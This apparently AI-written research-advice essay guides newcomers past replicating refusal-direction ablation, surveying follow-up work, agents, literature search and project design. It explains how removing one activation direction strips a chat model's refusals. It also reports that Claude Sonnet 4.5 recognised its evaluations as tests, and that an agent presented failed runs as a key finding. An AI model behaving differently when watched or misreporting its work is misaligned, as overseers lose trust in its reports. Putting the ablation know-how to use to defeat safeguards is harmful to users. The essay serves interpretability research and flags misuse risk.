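# Choosing a new research project after replicating refusal-direction ablation

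## The refusal-direction result and the questions it left

In refusal-direction ablation, a researcher compares a chat model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests, finds one direction along which they differ, removes that direction while the model runs, and checks whether the model still refuses. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 13 chat models the refusal of harmful requests depends largely on one such direction. The paper came out in June and appeared at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, later that year.

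Many newcomers to AI safety research now start by reproducing the refusal-direction result. Neel Nanda, who supervised the work, later commented on *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the forum post that previewed the paper. He wrote that for a time it was a common reason people gave for getting into mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. Someone who has reproduced the result has working code and a 2024 finding that later work has qualified, and what to do next depends on what the original evidence did not establish.

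### Directions in the residual stream

The experiment needs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, because researchers have to read and change the model's activations. A commercial chat service usually returns only text.

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a transformer (the design behind most current language models) keeps a vector, which is a list of typically thousands of numbers. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads the vector and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. In this report, an activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token.

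To find a direction related to refusal, researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and average its activations at a chosen layer and token. They do the same for harmless requests and subtract the second average from the first. The result, called the difference-in-means vector, points from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, and its length is the distance between the two.

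Directional ablation removes whatever part of an activation lies along such a vector. Write x for the activation and r for the vector, rescaled to length 1. Then

x' = x − r(r·x)

The dot product r·x measures how far x extends along r, and the formula subtracts that much of r from x. In two dimensions, with r = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), the dot product is 3, so ablation turns (3, 4) into (0, 4).

Activation addition, also called steering, pushes the other way:

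x' = x + r

Addition uses r at its original length. If the two averages in the example lay 4 units apart along the first axis, addition would turn (3, 4) into (7, 4). Ablation sets the component along r to zero whatever its size, while addition shifts every activation by the same amount.

### The 2024 experiment

Arditi and colleagues studied five model families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) at sizes from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The developers had used different kinds of post-training, which teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions and to refuse. Some relied on fine-tuning and others on preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the answers that raters prefer.

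For each model, the team computed difference-in-means vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, at every layer and at each of the fixed template tokens that follow the user's request. They then used another 32 requests of each kind to choose the vector whose removal lowered refusal most, provided that adding it caused refusal and removing it barely affected the model on harmless requests. This vector is called the refusal direction because the team selected it for its effect on refusal when added or removed.

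The tests used 100 new harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public set covering ten categories such as fraud, malware and harassment, and 100 new harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The team scored each answer to a harmful request twice. The first score recorded whether the answer contained a stock refusal phrase, so it missed refusals worded differently. The second came from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content.

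The models originally refused nearly all the harmful requests, but ablating the direction at every layer and token made refusals rare. For Llama-3 8B, the share of answers with a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that Llama Guard 2 classified as safe fell from 97% to 15%. The 1% and 15% differ because an answer can contain no refusal and still be harmless, as when one ablated model was asked for proof that the Earth is flat and explained that it is round.

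Adding the direction had the opposite effect. Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Benchmark scores suggest that ablation doesn't stop refusals simply by damaging the model. The average loss on tests of general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics was under 1%. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, on which all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions on conspiracies and stereotypes are close to the kinds of requests that models refuse.

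The new finding in 2024 was that removing a single direction blocks refusal in free-form answers across multiple models. Newcomers tend to assume that more of the work was new, and Nanda notes in a comment on the forum post that people often credit the paper with inventing steering vectors. Other groups had already extracted concept directions from contrasting prompts and used them to change what models write. The post itself calls the addition result unsurprising, since a 2023 study had added a harmfulness direction to one model and raised its refusal of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points.

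### What a successful replication establishes

Arditi and colleagues called the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, gives the usual definitions. A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Ablation tests necessity, and the models did stop refusing. Addition tests sufficiency, but less strictly than the survey's definition requires, because the rest of the model keeps running as usual. The addition experiment shows that the direction is enough to cause refusal in an otherwise normal model.

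A direction that passes both tests may not be the only one that does. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) has since reported several independent directions that control refusal.

How far the claim reaches is a question about causal evidence in general, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal as their worked example. They sort evidence into three levels:

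- **Association.** If activations at some layer predict refusal, one may say that refusal is decodable there. One may not say that the layer computes it.
- **Intervention.** If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, one may say that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions. One may not call it *the* refusal mechanism, or assume that the effect carries over to new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal).
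- **Counterfactual.** This concerns a single prompt on which the model complied, and asks which change to the activations would have made it refuse. An answer holds for that one run and does not extend to other inputs without a model of how the parts interact.

Ablation and addition are interventions, so a successful replication supports the claim that changing activations along r changes how often the tested model refuses requests like those in the experiment. Repeating the experiment on a model from the original list confirms that the code works and the finding is real, while using a new model adds one more case.

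Replicating the result does not show what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might stand for "harm" or "danger", or for nothing a person could name. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) give a mathematical reason for caution in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Adding a small vector v changes the model's output by approximately Jv, where the matrix J records how sensitive the output is to each part of the activation. If another vector w has no effect on the output, so that Jw = 0, then J(v + w) = Jv. The vectors v and v + w point in different directions but produce the same behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot show which one the model uses.

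The experiments fit the argument. Across two models and five traits, including politeness and formality, adding random perpendicular vectors to a steering vector shifted the measured trait by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. This is limited evidence about refusal, because refusal was not among the traits and the proof covers addition at small strengths, not ablation. In one case, two vectors that pointed in partly opposite directions gave nearly the same sentiment scores, which would also happen if neither vector changed sentiment much.

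A more practical worry is that removing *any* direction might disturb a behaviour. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of divergent response modes in large models, tests for this with a control that can be applied directly to refusal. The experimenters generated each test answer three times: with no change, with the fitted direction removed, and with a random direction removed. Removing the random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 answers in one half of the data and 44 of 50 in the other, but left the behaviour in place. They also fitted the direction separately on each half. The two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, so the estimate did not depend on a few particular prompts. Including both checks would make a replication considerably more convincing.

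### What the paper left open

**What computes the refusal direction**

The team originally looked for the circuit behind refusal, meaning the specific attention heads and neurons that produce it. According to the forum post, they found rough outlines of one, learned little from it, and switched to studying directions. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a short follow-up from a two-week research sprint, describes refusal in three stages. Early and middle layers compute whether to refuse, middle layers represent the result along the refusal direction (the stage the 2024 paper covers), and later layers convert it into an apology.

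The follow-up examined which features in earlier layers of Gemma-2-2b activate the refusal direction. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, few of which are active at once. The experimenters calculated which changes at layer 5 would most increase the signal along the refusal direction at layer 15, found the features that matched, and added them to the model's activations on requests it normally answers. For a question about a laboratory experiment with bacteria, one of the features represented infectious disease, and adding it made the model refuse and warn of a dangerous pathogen. The method gives readable answers, but the evidence is three hand-written prompts in one small model, and the choice of layer 5 was arbitrary.

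*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tests whether refusal draws on a model's wider sense of right and wrong. The experiment copied parts of the activations that encode moral content from one request to a matched one and measured how much of the refusal response moved with them. In OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training checkpoints, copying a single harm direction affected refusal nearly as much as copying more of the moral content, but the model's moral judgments kept shifting as more was copied. This causal result rests on 42 request pairs in one model, and a similar check on Llama-3.1-8B pointed the other way.

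**Where the refusal direction comes from.** Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from four chat models and looked for it in the corresponding base models, the versions before post-training. Harmful prompts already produced activations aligned with it, so they suggested that post-training repurposes an existing representation. Reblitz-Richardson reached nearly the opposite view for OLMo-3, where the base model's own harmful-minus-harmless direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the final refusal direction. These measurements can both be right, since a base model may carry some signal along the later refusal direction but mainly distinguish harmful from harmless requests along another. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) also finds no working refusal direction in an OLMo base model. It finds one after supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training,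 but cannot isolate the cause because it compares released checkpoints.

**Do other kinds of refusal share the same direction?** Models also decline requests that are incomplete, that exceed their abilities, or that treat them as a person with a body. The 2024 experiment used only harmful requests to find the refusal direction and test its removal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues ablated the safety direction, and models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the time in these other categories.

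The system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer places before the user's message, affects some model families more than others after the refusal direction is removed. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from Llama-2 7B and Qwen 7B and tried twelve system prompts on each. Llama-2 answered an average of 30.0% of harmful requests, with a standard deviation of 23.3 percentage points between prompts. Qwen answered an average of 76.7%, with a standard deviation of only 5.9 points. The team first suspected the wording of the default prompts, because Llama-2's contains safety guidelines and Qwen's is a single bland sentence. But giving Qwen the Llama-2 prompt lowered its rate only from 79.2% to 75.5%, and they left the explanation to a more systematic study.

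*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a later behavioural study, finds that system prompts mostly make models more inclined to refuse both harmful and harmless requests, rather than better at telling them apart. It leaves the internal mechanism to future research. The Llama-2 figures suggest that the mechanism may involve more than the refusal direction. Ablation removes that direction at every layer and token, so if a system prompt brings refusals back, they must depend on something else. However, the figures count harmful answers, and part of the drop in those could come from answers that were harmless without being refusals.

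## How new a first research project needs to be

A first project can contain nothing new and still be worth doing, if its purpose is to teach the person who does it. A project meant to inform other researchers has to add something, though not necessarily a new method. For refusal, the possible additions include:

- **A repeated result.** Another run of the 2024 experiment on a model from the original list would add little. Repeating Reblitz-Richardson's test of whether refusal draws on moral content would add more, because the evidence is thin and the two models tested disagree.
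- **A test of a known claim where it might fail.** Joad and colleagues did this when they tried ablation on requests that models decline for reasons other than harm.
- **An explanation.** The 2024 paper left open why some system prompts make Llama-2 answer fewer harmful requests even after ablation. An account of what those prompts change inside the model would be a contribution.
- **A method that beats a baseline**, which is a simpler method for the same job. A harm monitor (a classifier that flags harmful requests) could read activations along the refusal direction. It would have to catch more harmful requests than a classifier that reads only the text, at the same rate of false alarms.
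- **A well-analysed negative result.** Arditi and colleagues tested their first explanation for the difference between Llama-2 and Qwen, the wording of the default system prompts, and reported that it had largely failed.

### Nanda's advice on novelty and taste

In September 2025, Nanda advised newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics, then a few weeks on throwaway projects lasting days each. He told them not to worry about novelty in these projects, which are meant to teach skills with quick feedback, such as running and interpreting experiments.

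Research taste, an experienced researcher's intuition for which ideas are promising, develops slowly because a researcher may wait months to learn whether a choice was good. Nanda suggests that newcomers make up for their lack of it by extending an existing paper in a small way or taking a problem from a mentor. He also warns that they often become confident in their ideas before they have learned to doubt the bad ones, though he thinks pursuing one or two such ideas and finding them wrong is a useful lesson.

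He expects researchers to check more carefully what others have already done as their projects get longer. He says repeating earlier work by accident is a common mistake, with little excuse now that language models can search the literature. He considers deliberate replication entirely reasonable, even when the aim is to show that the earlier work was poor. He is sure that at least one paper he had recently co-authored is substantially false.

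How useful it is to repeat an experiment can depend on whether the researcher knows the earlier result. Knowing it lets them choose the model, prompts and controls that test the result where it is weakest. Otherwise, they will probably repeat the easy case and won't be able to say what agreement or disagreement would mean.

### Whether refusal directions are a fad

Nanda also warns against fads in later projects, meaning lines of research that are popular for a year or so, make some progress, run into many limitations and lose the field's interest. Newcomers are especially vulnerable to fads because they learn the field from papers written while the topic was still popular.

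His main example is incremental work on sparse autoencoders. He means small improvements to their design and papers that test them on a chosen task. He includes some of his own papers and acknowledges that calling this work a fad is controversial. He thinks it made sense while the technique might still have transformed the field. He doesn't object to using sparse autoencoders as a tool in a project with another purpose.

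In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how his team came to this view. In early 2024, the team tried to improve scores for how well sparse autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations in readable form, and he doubts that he learned much. The team then asked what sparse autoencoders were good for. They worked well when researchers didn't know what was going on in a model and needed hypotheses, but did worse than steering vectors and linear probes (classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations) when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

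The fad argument applies only partly to refusal directions. Difference-in-means, the technique behind them, is one of the simple methods that did best in those comparisons, so the history of sparse autoencoders gives no reason to abandon it. The argument applies more strongly to a project that removes the refusal direction from yet another chat model, because the researcher starts with a tool and looks for somewhere to apply it, as in the projects Nanda criticises. The question is also close to saturated, meaning that recent papers agree so well that another repetition would change few expectations.

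Other questions about refusal still need a lot of work. The papers disagree about whether a base model already contains a usable refusal direction, and about how much of a model's moral knowledge refusal draws on. The topic's popularity is a poor reason to avoid these questions.

### Leaving refusal, or staying with it

Nanda's team now starts with a safety problem and then chooses a technique. A researcher first picks what Nanda calls a "North Star", something that would help advanced AI go well, and then a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards it. The proxy task guards against false findings, which researchers can easily fool themselves into believing, and against true findings that are of no use.

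His leading example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The model appeared to behave perfectly, but it had recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found the difference between its activations on prompts suggesting a test and on prompts suggesting a real user, then subtracted that difference. The model then seemed to stop treating the evaluation as a test, so the researchers could resume measuring its behaviour.

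That is nearly the same arithmetic as in the refusal experiment, so someone who has replicated the 2024 paper could reuse the code to study evaluation awareness. They would need to write new prompts and a new test of behaviour.

In his 2025 advice, Nanda recommended work on model organisms, which are models that researchers give a hidden goal or a false belief so that they can check whether a detection method works. He also thought the field was neglecting reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. He considered two other fields more neglected than interpretability: AI control (how to use models safely even if they are untrustworthy) and scalable oversight (how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves).

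The reasons to stay in the same area are mostly practical. Someone who has replicated the result already has working code and an effect known to be large. If a new measurement fails to detect that effect in a model where ablation clearly works, the problem is probably the measurement, and a newcomer can find this out in an afternoon. In an unfamiliar area, the same failure could mean a bug, a bad dataset or a false hypothesis. Nanda also tells beginners to look for fast feedback.

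A refusal project can meet the pragmatic standard too. The safety goal might be a model that refuses dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones (over-refusal). The proxy task could be measured by the share of harmful requests the model refuses at a fixed rate of over-refusal.

For the first few weeks the practical case for staying seems to me the stronger one.

 For a project lasting months it weakens, because convenience won't make anyone care about the answer, and the skills transfer to other problems anyway.

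### What AI research agents change

An AI research agent is a language model that plans experiments, writes and runs the code, and reads the output with little human help. Agents already work on problems close to refusal. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of agents ten alignment failures to reduce through training, including a small open-weight model's compliance with jailbreaks. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, while the study's human researchers earned $150 an hour. The best result for each failure was the top score among roughly 150 methods.

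If routine variations take this little work, more of a project's value should come from choosing the question and interpreting the results. Two evaluations from late 2026 support this inference unevenly.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested experimental judgment separately from coding. The model under test proposed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions from the results. Each of the eight machine-learning tasks had a budget of 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor, and 24 human experts worked under the same conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempt on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. Designing the next experiment is therefore getting cheap too, at least when the goal is a higher score on a well-defined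 task.

Claude Fable 5.1 was weaker at interpreting results. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the people with the strongest runs first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Failing to repeat experiments would also hurt a refusal study, where a three-point change on 100 requests can easily be due to chance.

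*TasteVal* can't show whether people choose better questions than models, because Jaffe and Sherburn fixed the research problem in advance. It also doesn't show that people are more inventive. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a structurally new component, but none of the human ones did either. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models became roughly half as efficient, which is suggestive but, with so few tasks, not statistically significant. Many interpretability projects begin without a score, and someone has to decide what to measure.

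The second evaluation used ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, not even the two models at the top of its capabilities index, so a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that an agent's work can go unchecked.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that, in an earlier round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. Astra then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A refusal experiment could go wrong in the same way if an agent counted cut-off answers as refusals.

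*TasteVal* and this earlier round therefore both support the claim about reading results. The claim about choosing questions is less certain. Hong and her co-workers found that models could suggest promising research directions but had more trouble turning them into feasible experiments, which suggests that ideas alone are not scarce.

Judging between ideas may be harder. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way. The benchmark includes only pairs on which the researchers were confident and the scores were far apart. Researchers agreed just 53% of the time before discussing the proposals with one another.

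*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports a similar pattern in political science. Graders compared AI models' proposals with condensed versions of a leading scholar's published papers. They usually preferred the 2026 models' study designs but found the models' questions less valuable. The human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better, so the human advantage in choosing questions is hard to measure.

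Chen and colleagues found that AI agents performed about as well when they chose their own research direction (30 runs) as when they started from experienced researchers' ideas (another 30). But people had already chosen the failures and the benchmarks, so the result casts doubt on the value of suggesting a method to an agent and provides little evidence about the value of human guidance in deciding what to measure.

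Agents also do worse when the task calls for a discovery. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to find a new training technique as good as one in a human-written paper the agents had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement.

For a newcomer, a plain variation on existing work is the kind of project losing value fastest, because anyone with a few hundred dollars can have an AI agent do one. Doing it by hand still teaches research skills. But it would be unwise to plan a long project around what agents currently do badly, because the efficiency of the best models on Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

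### Four questions for any candidate project

Two candidate projects illustrate the questions. One is to remove the refusal direction from a newly released chat model. The other is to investigate why system prompts reduce harmful answers in Llama-2 after ablation.

**Who would change their mind?** The answer should name a group of people and something they believe. Few researchers doubt that ablation would greatly reduce refusal in another ordinary chat model. The Llama-2 project could change the mind of anyone who thinks removing the direction eliminates refusal completely.

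**What result would be surprising?** It helps to write down the expected numbers before running an experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn made one model reason for longer between experiments, it commonly recorded numerical predictions and conditions for stopping early. In the Llama-2 project, the expected result is that the system prompts bring back real refusals. It would be surprising if most of the extra harmless answers were not refusals, and that would leave much less to explain. If every likely outcome would lead to the same write-up, the experiment is probably not worth running.

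A new method needs a simpler baseline to compare against, and an explanation needs a control that could prove it wrong. For example, to test whether the safety wording in Llama-2's system prompt reduces harmful answers, one control is a prompt of similar length with no safety content. If that prompt reduces harmful answers just as much, the safety wording is not the cause.

**Who could misuse the output?** Anyone who wants harmful answers can immediately use a chat model with its refusals removed. Explaining what keeps Llama-2 refusing could help developers strengthen its refusals, but could also show an attacker what else to remove. Asking this at the start leaves time to change the design, for example to measure which system prompts make refusal more robust instead of searching for ways to defeat those prompts.

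## Checking prior work: new languages and new model families

A project can change people's minds only if nobody has already answered its question. *ScholarQuest* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for literature search, counts 284,162 submissions in 2025 to arXiv, the main server for preprints (papers that researchers post before peer review). That is almost 780 a day. A newcomer needs to check only the few papers that bear on one specific claim, and a day or two of organised searching should be enough.

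### A search procedure

1. Write the question as a claim that could be false. "Refusal directions in other languages" is a topic. "A refusal direction computed from Tajik prompts also controls refusal in English" is a claim, and a reader can tell whether an earlier paper tested it. Most projects contain two or three claims, and each needs its own search.

2. Search for each claim in several short wordings, because titles often leave out "refusal direction". Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, studied how refusal fails across 18 languages, and neither "refusal" nor "direction" appears in their title. Other words to try are "safety alignment", "steering", "harmfulness", "cross-lingual" and "abliteration", a common name for editing refusal out of a model's weights. It also helps to search for particular languages or models by name.

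3. Follow citations forward. Google Scholar lists the papers that cite the 2024 paper and can search within that list. The same search is worth running on its best-known successors, such as Wollschläger and colleagues' paper on multiple directions and, for languages, *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

4. Search forums and workshop programmes. Many replications appear only as posts on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, two linked sites where AI safety researchers discuss early work. Workshop papers can turn up in odd places. Ifebi and her co-authors presented theirs at a workshop on technical AI governance, where someone interested in model internals might not look.

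5. Read the related-work section of the newest paper found, since its authors have recently done a similar search. This isn't enough alone. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, does not cite *Minionese*, which came out three months earlier, although both papers start from the work of Wang and colleagues. Following citations forward from that 2025 paper leads to both.

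6. Keep a log of each query, with the site, the date, the closest papers, and a sentence on how each differs from the claim. Repeat the search before starting the experiments, halfway through, and before posting the results. The repeats are quick, because the log shows which queries worked and only papers newer than the last date need reading.

### What AI search tools find and miss

The best evidence for following citations is *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (Sahu, Charlin and Pal, 2026), which tried to recover the reference lists of 250 computer science papers automatically. Keyword searches found less than 20% of the references. Also collecting the references of the papers found, and then the references of those, raised this to more than 80%.

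However, reaching 80% required about 10,000 candidates per paper, and the best method's top 100 contained only 22% of the references. Following citations therefore works best when the claim is narrow, because a reader can then discard most candidates by title.

Citation trails also favour people who know each other. Sahu and colleagues found that authors cited themselves or their co-authors about 2.5 times as often as the best automated rankings selected such work. Citation trails can therefore easily miss an outsider's first paper, which is one reason to keep the keyword and forum searches.

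AI agents can do much of the searching. Pan and colleagues gave several language models the same search tools and 100 research questions. The best, GPT-5.6-Sol, found 65% of the relevant papers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 42%. GPT-5.6-Sol tried many variants of its queries, which averaged three words. Google Scholar found about 10% on a larger set of questions from the same benchmark, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Models released since then probably find more.

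The agents did worst on questions that exclude something. GPT-5.6-Sol found 82% of the relevant papers for questions about a particular task or dataset, but 41% for questions that set limits on what to include. On one question about remote but not local replication, the three search systems in the study treated the excluded term as a keyword and found none of the eight relevant papers. Someone interested in refusal outside the major languages would do better to search for "refusal Tajik" or "refusal Yoruba" than for "refusal in languages other than English and Chinese".

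Letting an agent search for longer may not help much. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a benchmark for finding papers that could inspire new research, about half of the target papers appeared in none of an agent's searches. The first search returned about two-thirds of the targets the agent did see, and follow-up searches added few. In some of the runs the researchers traced, the follow-ups narrowed to a subtopic and missed the targets. Running several fresh searches with different wordings is probably a better use of time than one long session.

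Asking a model whether an idea is new is riskier than asking it to find papers. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested seven automated novelty checks on published papers disguised as new proposals and on AI-generated ideas that researchers later published. The checks that rejected the most disguised papers also tended to reject the most ideas that were later published.

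Liu and colleagues' own method splits a proposal into claims, usually two or three, and rates how fully earlier work covers each one on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (fully covered). It caught 97% of the disguised papers and rejected only 1.5% of the ideas that researchers later published. But they had placed each original among at most 19 other papers, so the result shows that the method compares papers well once somebody has found the right ones. A newcomer can likewise find the ten closest papers, ask a model which claims each one covers, and check its answers against the papers themselves.

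Ideas suggested by a language model need their own search for prior work. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents. The experts judged that 24% of the documents paraphrased or borrowed heavily from existing work without acknowledgment. The models are now old, but automated plagiarism detectors also did poorly in the study, so researchers can't rely on software to catch the problem.

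Models also invent references. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found that nearly 300 papers from three leading language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 each cited at least one work that does not exist. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference.

It is safest to open every paper before citing it, because finding a title in a search doesn't prove that the paper exists. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication, and estimates that 79% of non-existent references get past arXiv's moderators. NeurIPS (2026) treats invented citations as a violation of its code of conduct, whichever tool produced them.

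### The procedure applied to languages

Arditi and colleagues used English prompts, so an obvious follow-up in 2024 was to test whether the refusal direction works in other languages. Wang and colleagues answered most of that question in May 2025. They translated the harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages, including German, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. Removing the direction computed from English prompts made models from four families answer a larger share of harmful requests in all 14 languages, including English.

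Wang and colleagues then computed directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts. Each direction worked in the other languages about as well as the English direction did. The directions were nearly parallel, which explains why they were interchangeable.

The result holds for what Wang and colleagues call safety-aligned languages, those in which a model reliably refuses harmful requests. Yoruba was the exception, with three models answering between 57% and 83% of harmful requests before anyone changed their activations, compared with less than 10% in English. The researchers warned that their findings might not extend to languages with extremely little training data.

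After that paper, testing Portuguese or Swedish would have added little. The open question was about low-resource languages. Little text or software exists for them, and models may hardly refuse at all in them.

The two 2026 papers addressed different parts of this question. In July, Ifebi and colleagues accepted that a shared direction exists and asked at which step refusal fails. A model might fail to recognise a request as harmful, or it might recognise the harm but not activate the refusal direction strongly enough. They used a refusal direction computed from English, so they left open whether a low-resource language has a working direction of its own.

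Ivanova studied that question in October with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on one model, Qwen2.5-14B. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the model answered. Each row after the first shows the effect of removing a direction computed from one language.

| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
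| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The English direction transferred to all three languages. The Bashkir and Tajik directions transferred poorly to English, where the model answered only 6% and 33% of harmful requests, respectively, after they were removed.

The high figures in the last two columns are misleading, because the model already answered most harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik. Ivanova corrects for this by measuring how much of the remaining room each removal used up:

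Δ = (after − before) / (1 − before)

For the English direction on Tajik requests, this gives (0.991 − 0.920) / (1 − 0.920), or about 0.89. The rise was only about seven points out of a possible eight. For the Tajik direction on Tajik requests, Δ is 0.

Ivanova concludes that directions from languages in which the model rarely refuses do not reliably control refusal in any language tested. The table supports this better for Bashkir than for Tajik. By the same formula, removing the Tajik direction achieved about 63% of the possible reduction in refusal in Belarusian and 30% in English. These effects are weaker than those of the English direction but not negligible, and removing a random direction as a control would show how much of them is specific to the Tajik direction.

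The formula is also unstable when a model already answers nearly everything. Removing the Bashkir direction lowered the share of Bashkir requests answered from 88% to 72%. Dividing that 16-point fall by the 12 points between 88% and 100% gives a Δ of −1.30, which is harder to interpret than the fall itself.

Ivanova reports confidence intervals, but they come from resampling the model's answers, so they don't cover errors in the directions. A model that seldom refuses in Bashkir provides few refusals for estimating the direction, so the estimate may be poor. The choice of layer may matter too. The English and Bashkir directions were nearly perpendicular at layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the English one, but were most alike around layers 35 to 40.

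The next question is narrower again, and several versions of it would suit a newcomer:

- Are the Bashkir and Tajik directions noisy estimates, or do these languages lack a working refusal direction? Fitting each direction on two halves of the prompts, as *From Behavior to Mechanism* did, would help to tell, because disagreement between the halves would point to noise.

- Can the English direction restore refusal where it is missing? Adding it cut the share of harmful requests answered from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. This helps users only if the model still answers harmless requests in those languages, so a follow-up should measure over-refusal as well.

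- Does poor separation explain weak refusal? Wang and colleagues argue that translated requests get past refusal because harmful and harmless activations lie closer together outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is near 1 for two cleanly separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. In Ivanova's model the scores fit the explanation, with English highest and Bashkir lowest. In Llama-3.1-8B they don't: Yoruba scored 0.32 and German 0.22, yet the model answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that Yoruba's harmful prompts score well because they cluster tightly, even though they are poorly separated from the harmless ones. A better measure of separation could settle whether the explanation holds.

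Someone who speaks a low-resource language has an advantage. Ivanova used knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi to check machine translations, and had the least confidence in the Bashkir ones. If a translation loses the harmful meaning of a request, an ordinary answer looks like a failure to refuse. A native speaker could correct the prompts and rerun the experiment on a second model, which would be a more useful replication than testing a new language with unchecked translations.

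### Repeating the experiment on new model families

The evidence that one direction largely controls refusal extends well beyond the original 13 models. Follow-up studies usually repeat the basic result first, even when replication is not their purpose. Wang and colleagues confirmed it on newer Qwen, Llama and Gemma models before studying other languages. Forum users also post replications, some covering six or more models.

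Young (2026, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*) has already compared current model releases with their predecessors and found that whether the newer model was more resistant to having refusal removed depended on the pair.

Just repeating the ablation on a new model family is therefore good practice but a weak research project. Finding a model on which ablation works less well would no longer be very surprising, since models are known to vary, and one more case would not explain why.

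A study of new models would still be worth doing if it tested a prediction, made in advance, about the cause. The most useful predictions concern the training recipe, because developers control it. Comparing two released versions of one model that differ in a single training step is a better test than comparing two ordinary releases, between which a developer may change the data, the architecture and the post-training all at once.

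A suitable prediction would be that the version with the extra step will keep at least 20 percentage points more of its refusals. Posting the prediction publicly, or saving it in a dated code repository, shows that it was made before the results.

The smaller the predicted effect, the more test prompts the study needs. If two models each refuse about half of 100 harmful requests, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to test a predicted gap of 20 points but not one of 5. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 770 requests per model, or somewhat fewer if both models receive the same requests and their answers tend to agree.

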